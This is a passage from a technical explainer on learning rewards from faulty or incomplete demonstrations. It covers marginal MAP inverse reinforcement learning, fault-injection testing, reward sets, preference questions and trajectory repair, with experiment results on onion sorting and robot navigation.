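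For each gap, the method also sums over the readings the sensor might have produced. It lists, step by step, the readings that could follow the last one before the gap, then works backwards from the first one after the gap to list those that could precede it. It keeps only the readings that appear in both lists. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with half the length of the gap. This search is not strictly necessary, because the probabilities of all possible readings add up to 1 for any true state and action. A complete sum over the missing readings therefore changes nothing, and the forward recursion can omit it.

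Suresh and Doshi first tested a 4-by-4 version of Bogert's fugitive problem, with two sectors to avoid on the way to a goal. They hid 10% to 40% of the steps, set the noise at 0% or 30%, and averaged the results over ten batches of ten trajectories at each setting. The noise affected only observations of the goal. At the 30% level, the camera had a 30% chance of recording a fugitive at the goal as being one sector back. A MAP method that ignored both faults had the highest inverse learning error. EM with an added observation model did better, and marginal MAP did best. Marginal MAP's error also rose more slowly than EM's as more steps were hidden, especially at 30% noise.

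The learned weights were less accurate than this ranking might suggest. With 30% noise and four hidden steps in each 15-step trajectory, marginal MAP estimated weights of −0.72, −0.84 and 0.69, against true weights of −0.5, −1 and 0.1. The signs and order are right, but one visit to the worse of the two sectors cancels out ten steps at the goal under the true reward and only about 1.2 under the learned reward. On a map where the shortest path crosses that sector, the two rewards could lead to different routes.

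The second test used 12 recordings of a person sorting onions, each with 135 steps. People walking past the camera hid about four steps per recording, or 3%, so Suresh and Doshi deleted more steps at random to test higher levels of missing data. They estimated that about 30% of readings were wrong because the vision software misjudged onions in changing light or misidentified the state. Marginal MAP again had a lower inverse learning error than EM and ran more than ten times faster. A robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions using each learned policy.

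| Result | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin by mistake | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left by mistake | 7 | 9 |
| Precision (share of binned onions that were blemished) | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall (share of blemished onions that reached the bin) | 0.767 | 0.64 |

The difference in precision is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in recall could be. The two batches also had different mixes of onions, with 30 blemished ones for marginal MAP and 25 for EM. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of summing over what is hidden, because EM with exact steps also maximises a summed likelihood, and the methods differ in their priors and in how they search for the best weights.

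Marginal MAP needs a known observation model and known gap positions. Arora and colleagues learn the observation model from video, which could relax the first requirement. Gap positions are usually clear from the data, but not when a camera starts recording only after it detects someone. Suresh and Doshi's likelihood also has no term for the chance of being hidden, so the learner cannot use the fact that a fugitive who disappears is probably under the trees. Suresh and Doshi's method and Bogert and Doshi's both assume a single task, so neither set of experiments tests the full sum over tasks, trajectories and readings.

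### Testing the reward before use

*Fault injection* tests a correction on data where the answer is known. The analyst adds the suspected fault to clean demonstrations at a known rate, runs the whole procedure, and compares the result with the reward learned from the clean data. For the courier, the analyst could take 1,000 reliable walks, delete half of those on the lawn, and swap the labels on 10% of the walks that remain. Correcting the faults in the wrong order would then give about 1.37 instead of 2, so the test would expose the mistake even though each formula is correct. A single run can mislead by chance, so repeating the injection about 20 times and averaging the results is worthwhile.

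Testing only on clean data can hide a method's failures. When Bogert and Doshi removed the people and the extra onions from their simulation, every method reached zero error with two demonstrations, including those that failed on the cluttered recordings. A fault added for testing also has to behave like the real one. Mai and colleagues deleted road links at random, so their results are not evidence about gaps that depend on the driver's route.

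If there are no clean demonstrations, the analyst can simulate some from the learned reward, add the assumed faults, and try to recover that reward. This tests whether the procedure can correct for those faults, but not whether the real data has the same ones.

The next test is to score the reward on clean demonstrations that were not used to fit it. A better fit to the faulty data is weak evidence because the reward may be fitting the fault. On another 1,000 walks from the camera that misreads 10% of them, the wrong gap of 1.42 scores about 24 units of log-likelihood higher than the true gap of 2 if the scoring treats every reading as correct. On 1,000 clean walks, the true gap scores about 21 units higher.

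Adding the observation model to the score does not resolve this either, because a gap of 2 with a 10% error rate predicts the same readings as a gap of 1.42 with a perfect camera.

The clean test set can be smaller than the original file. With 100 clean walks, the true gap scores higher than 1.42 about 87% of the time, and with 330, about 98%. Ideally, some walks would come from a different place, because a reward with the wrong balance between distance and grass can still predict walks past the original lawn perfectly.

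Varying the assumed fault rates also helps. The table does this for the file with 799 pavement and 142 lawn records. The calculation first reverses the misreading, then corrects for the trees.

| Assumed misreading rate | Gap if 40% of lawn walks survive | If 50% survive | If 60% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 12% | 2.25 | 2.47 | 2.66 |

The courier prefers the pavement in every cell, so a robot that only has to choose between these two routes can use any of these rewards. The strength of the preference is much less certain. An error of two percentage points in the misreading rate matters more here than an error of ten points in the survival rate, so the next test readings should measure how often the camera records the wrong route.

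When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, the analyst can also calculate the inverse learning error. This measures lost value, so it can be zero even if the learned reward is wrong. In the earlier example with two lawns, misreading led to a distance weight of 0.108 instead of 0.020 and a grass weight of 0.066 instead of 0.037. A planner using the learned weights still picks the pavement at the original lawn and loses nothing. At a building where the pavement route is 150 metres and the grass route is 70, it picks the grass and loses about one point per walk. The analyst therefore needs to measure the error in the places where the reward will be used. The error is also a sum of losses over states, so totals from different tasks cannot be compared.

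### When doubt remains

If these tests leave several rewards standing, the best response depends on what is still available.

| What is available | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Only the file, and a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour | Report a set of rewards |
| A demonstrator who can repeat the task | Ask for demonstrations of the uncertain features |
| A demonstrator who can answer a few questions | Ask targeted preference questions |
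| A reliable written description of the task | Repair the trajectories to match it |

Kim and colleagues keep the set of all rewards consistent with each demonstrator's allowance. They prove that adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and that the set can become accurate even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

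Their main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the rest, so when all 20 took part, 19 of them ignored any given shortcut. Kim and colleagues picked one reward from the set, favouring rewards that separated the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. They measured how far the best behaviour under the true reward fell short of optimal under the chosen reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because a reward fitted to the pooled data favours the common habit of ignoring shortcuts.

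They also trained a reward on a small language model, using five demonstrators who each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned reward scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a reward that treats all answers alike.

In both experiments, the demonstrators lacked knowledge but their behaviour was recorded accurately. Shrinking the set of possible rewards helps here, but it is risky when the records are faulty, because a misreading can exclude the true reward and further data cannot restore it. If the set becomes empty, at least one allowance is too small or the demonstrators have different aims, but even a non-empty set may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous allowances and tightening them gradually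 while checking performance on validation data.

**More demonstrations.** Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that the demonstrations left unclear. They give each feature i its own consistency βᵢ as well as its weight θᵢ:

P(τ) ∝ e^(Σᵢ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(τ))

The data depend only on the product of how much the person cares about a feature and how much attention they paid to it, so a feature they don't care about looks the same as one they ignored. In both cases, the feature's value varies widely between demonstrations. The method compares this variation with simulations where the demonstrator optimises the feature and simulations where they don't, and uses a language model to rule out irrelevant features. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. When fitting the reward, the learner relies on the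 new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the others.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The first ten demonstrations neglected one or two features. Adding up to five demonstrations aimed at the neglected features generally improved the learned reward more than adding the same number aimed at random features. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature when asking for more demonstrations raised the score of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016.

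Most of this benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations given after an explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. With the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation mainly justified assuming that people had attended to the named feature. The robot always named the right feature in this study, but it might not if the recorded data were faulty. For example, a noisy distance sensor makes the recorded distance vary widely even if the person controls the distance carefully, and new demonstrations recorded with the same sensor would have the same problem.

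A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with preference questions, in which a person chooses between two simulated movements. The learner keeps what it inferred about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the unclear ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.

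Across 20 simulated cases, this beat standard preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, with a largest improvement of 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the learned reward improved with either the new starting point or an explanation of what to focus on, and it improved more with both. People rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm in the earlier study. But overall workload was not significantly lower, and the ratings came from different groups of people.

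The study gave the learner the correct list of unclear features. In simulation, when the learner wrongly put a well-demonstrated feature on the list, it discarded a good estimate and started from a worse reward, which took several answers to repair. With explanations, the reward sometimes improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because people who focus on one feature do not reveal how to balance it against the others.

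Asking questions helps when a record is faulty, because the answers don't pass through the sensor. Questions can also cover situations missing from the file. The courier's walks past one lawn could not show whether the courier minds only grass or distance too, but it would help to ask which route the courier would take at the building with 200 metres of pavement or 70 of grass. With the weights from the opening section, where the gap at the lawn was 1.39, a courier who minds only grass takes the pavement there 80% of the time, and one who also minds distance takes it 2.6% of the time. If answers follow the same choice model as walks, an answer of pavement favours the grass-only explanation by about 30 to one, and an answer of grass favours the other by about five to one.

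**Trajectory repair.** *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formal description of the task, such as "reach the goal and stay there without hitting anything". When a demonstration breaks these rules, a program looks for the closest trajectory that satisfies them and that an approximate model of the vehicle allows. The program measures closeness by summing the distances between the original and repaired positions at each time step.

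Puranic and colleagues repaired 50 demonstrations for each task, then trained new policies with extra reward for staying near the repaired paths. On a 10-by-10 grid, the policies learned faster than with a reward given only at the goal. In a navigation task with one robot, the method and an expert-designed reward both had a 100% success rate and similar numbers of obstacle violations. With two robots, both again always succeeded, but the repaired demonstrations reduced the penalty for obstacle violations by 47%. The demonstrations came from partly trained or careless software agents, so the tests did not include human behaviour or sensor errors. Puranic and colleagues also warn that a path repaired for one layout can be misleading when the obstacles move.

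This method suits someone who already knows the task and wants a robot to perform it. The reward comes from the written rules, and the extra reward for staying near the demonstrations does not change the best policy. The demonstrations speed up learning, but the method does not use them to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Using repaired trajectories for IRL is riskier, because the repairs can erase evidence of real preferences. If the rules forbid walking on grass, the program moves every lawn crossing onto the pavement, and the courier's inferred gap becomes infinite. Rules that describe only physical limits, such as walls and top speeds, avoid this problem because no real walk can break them.
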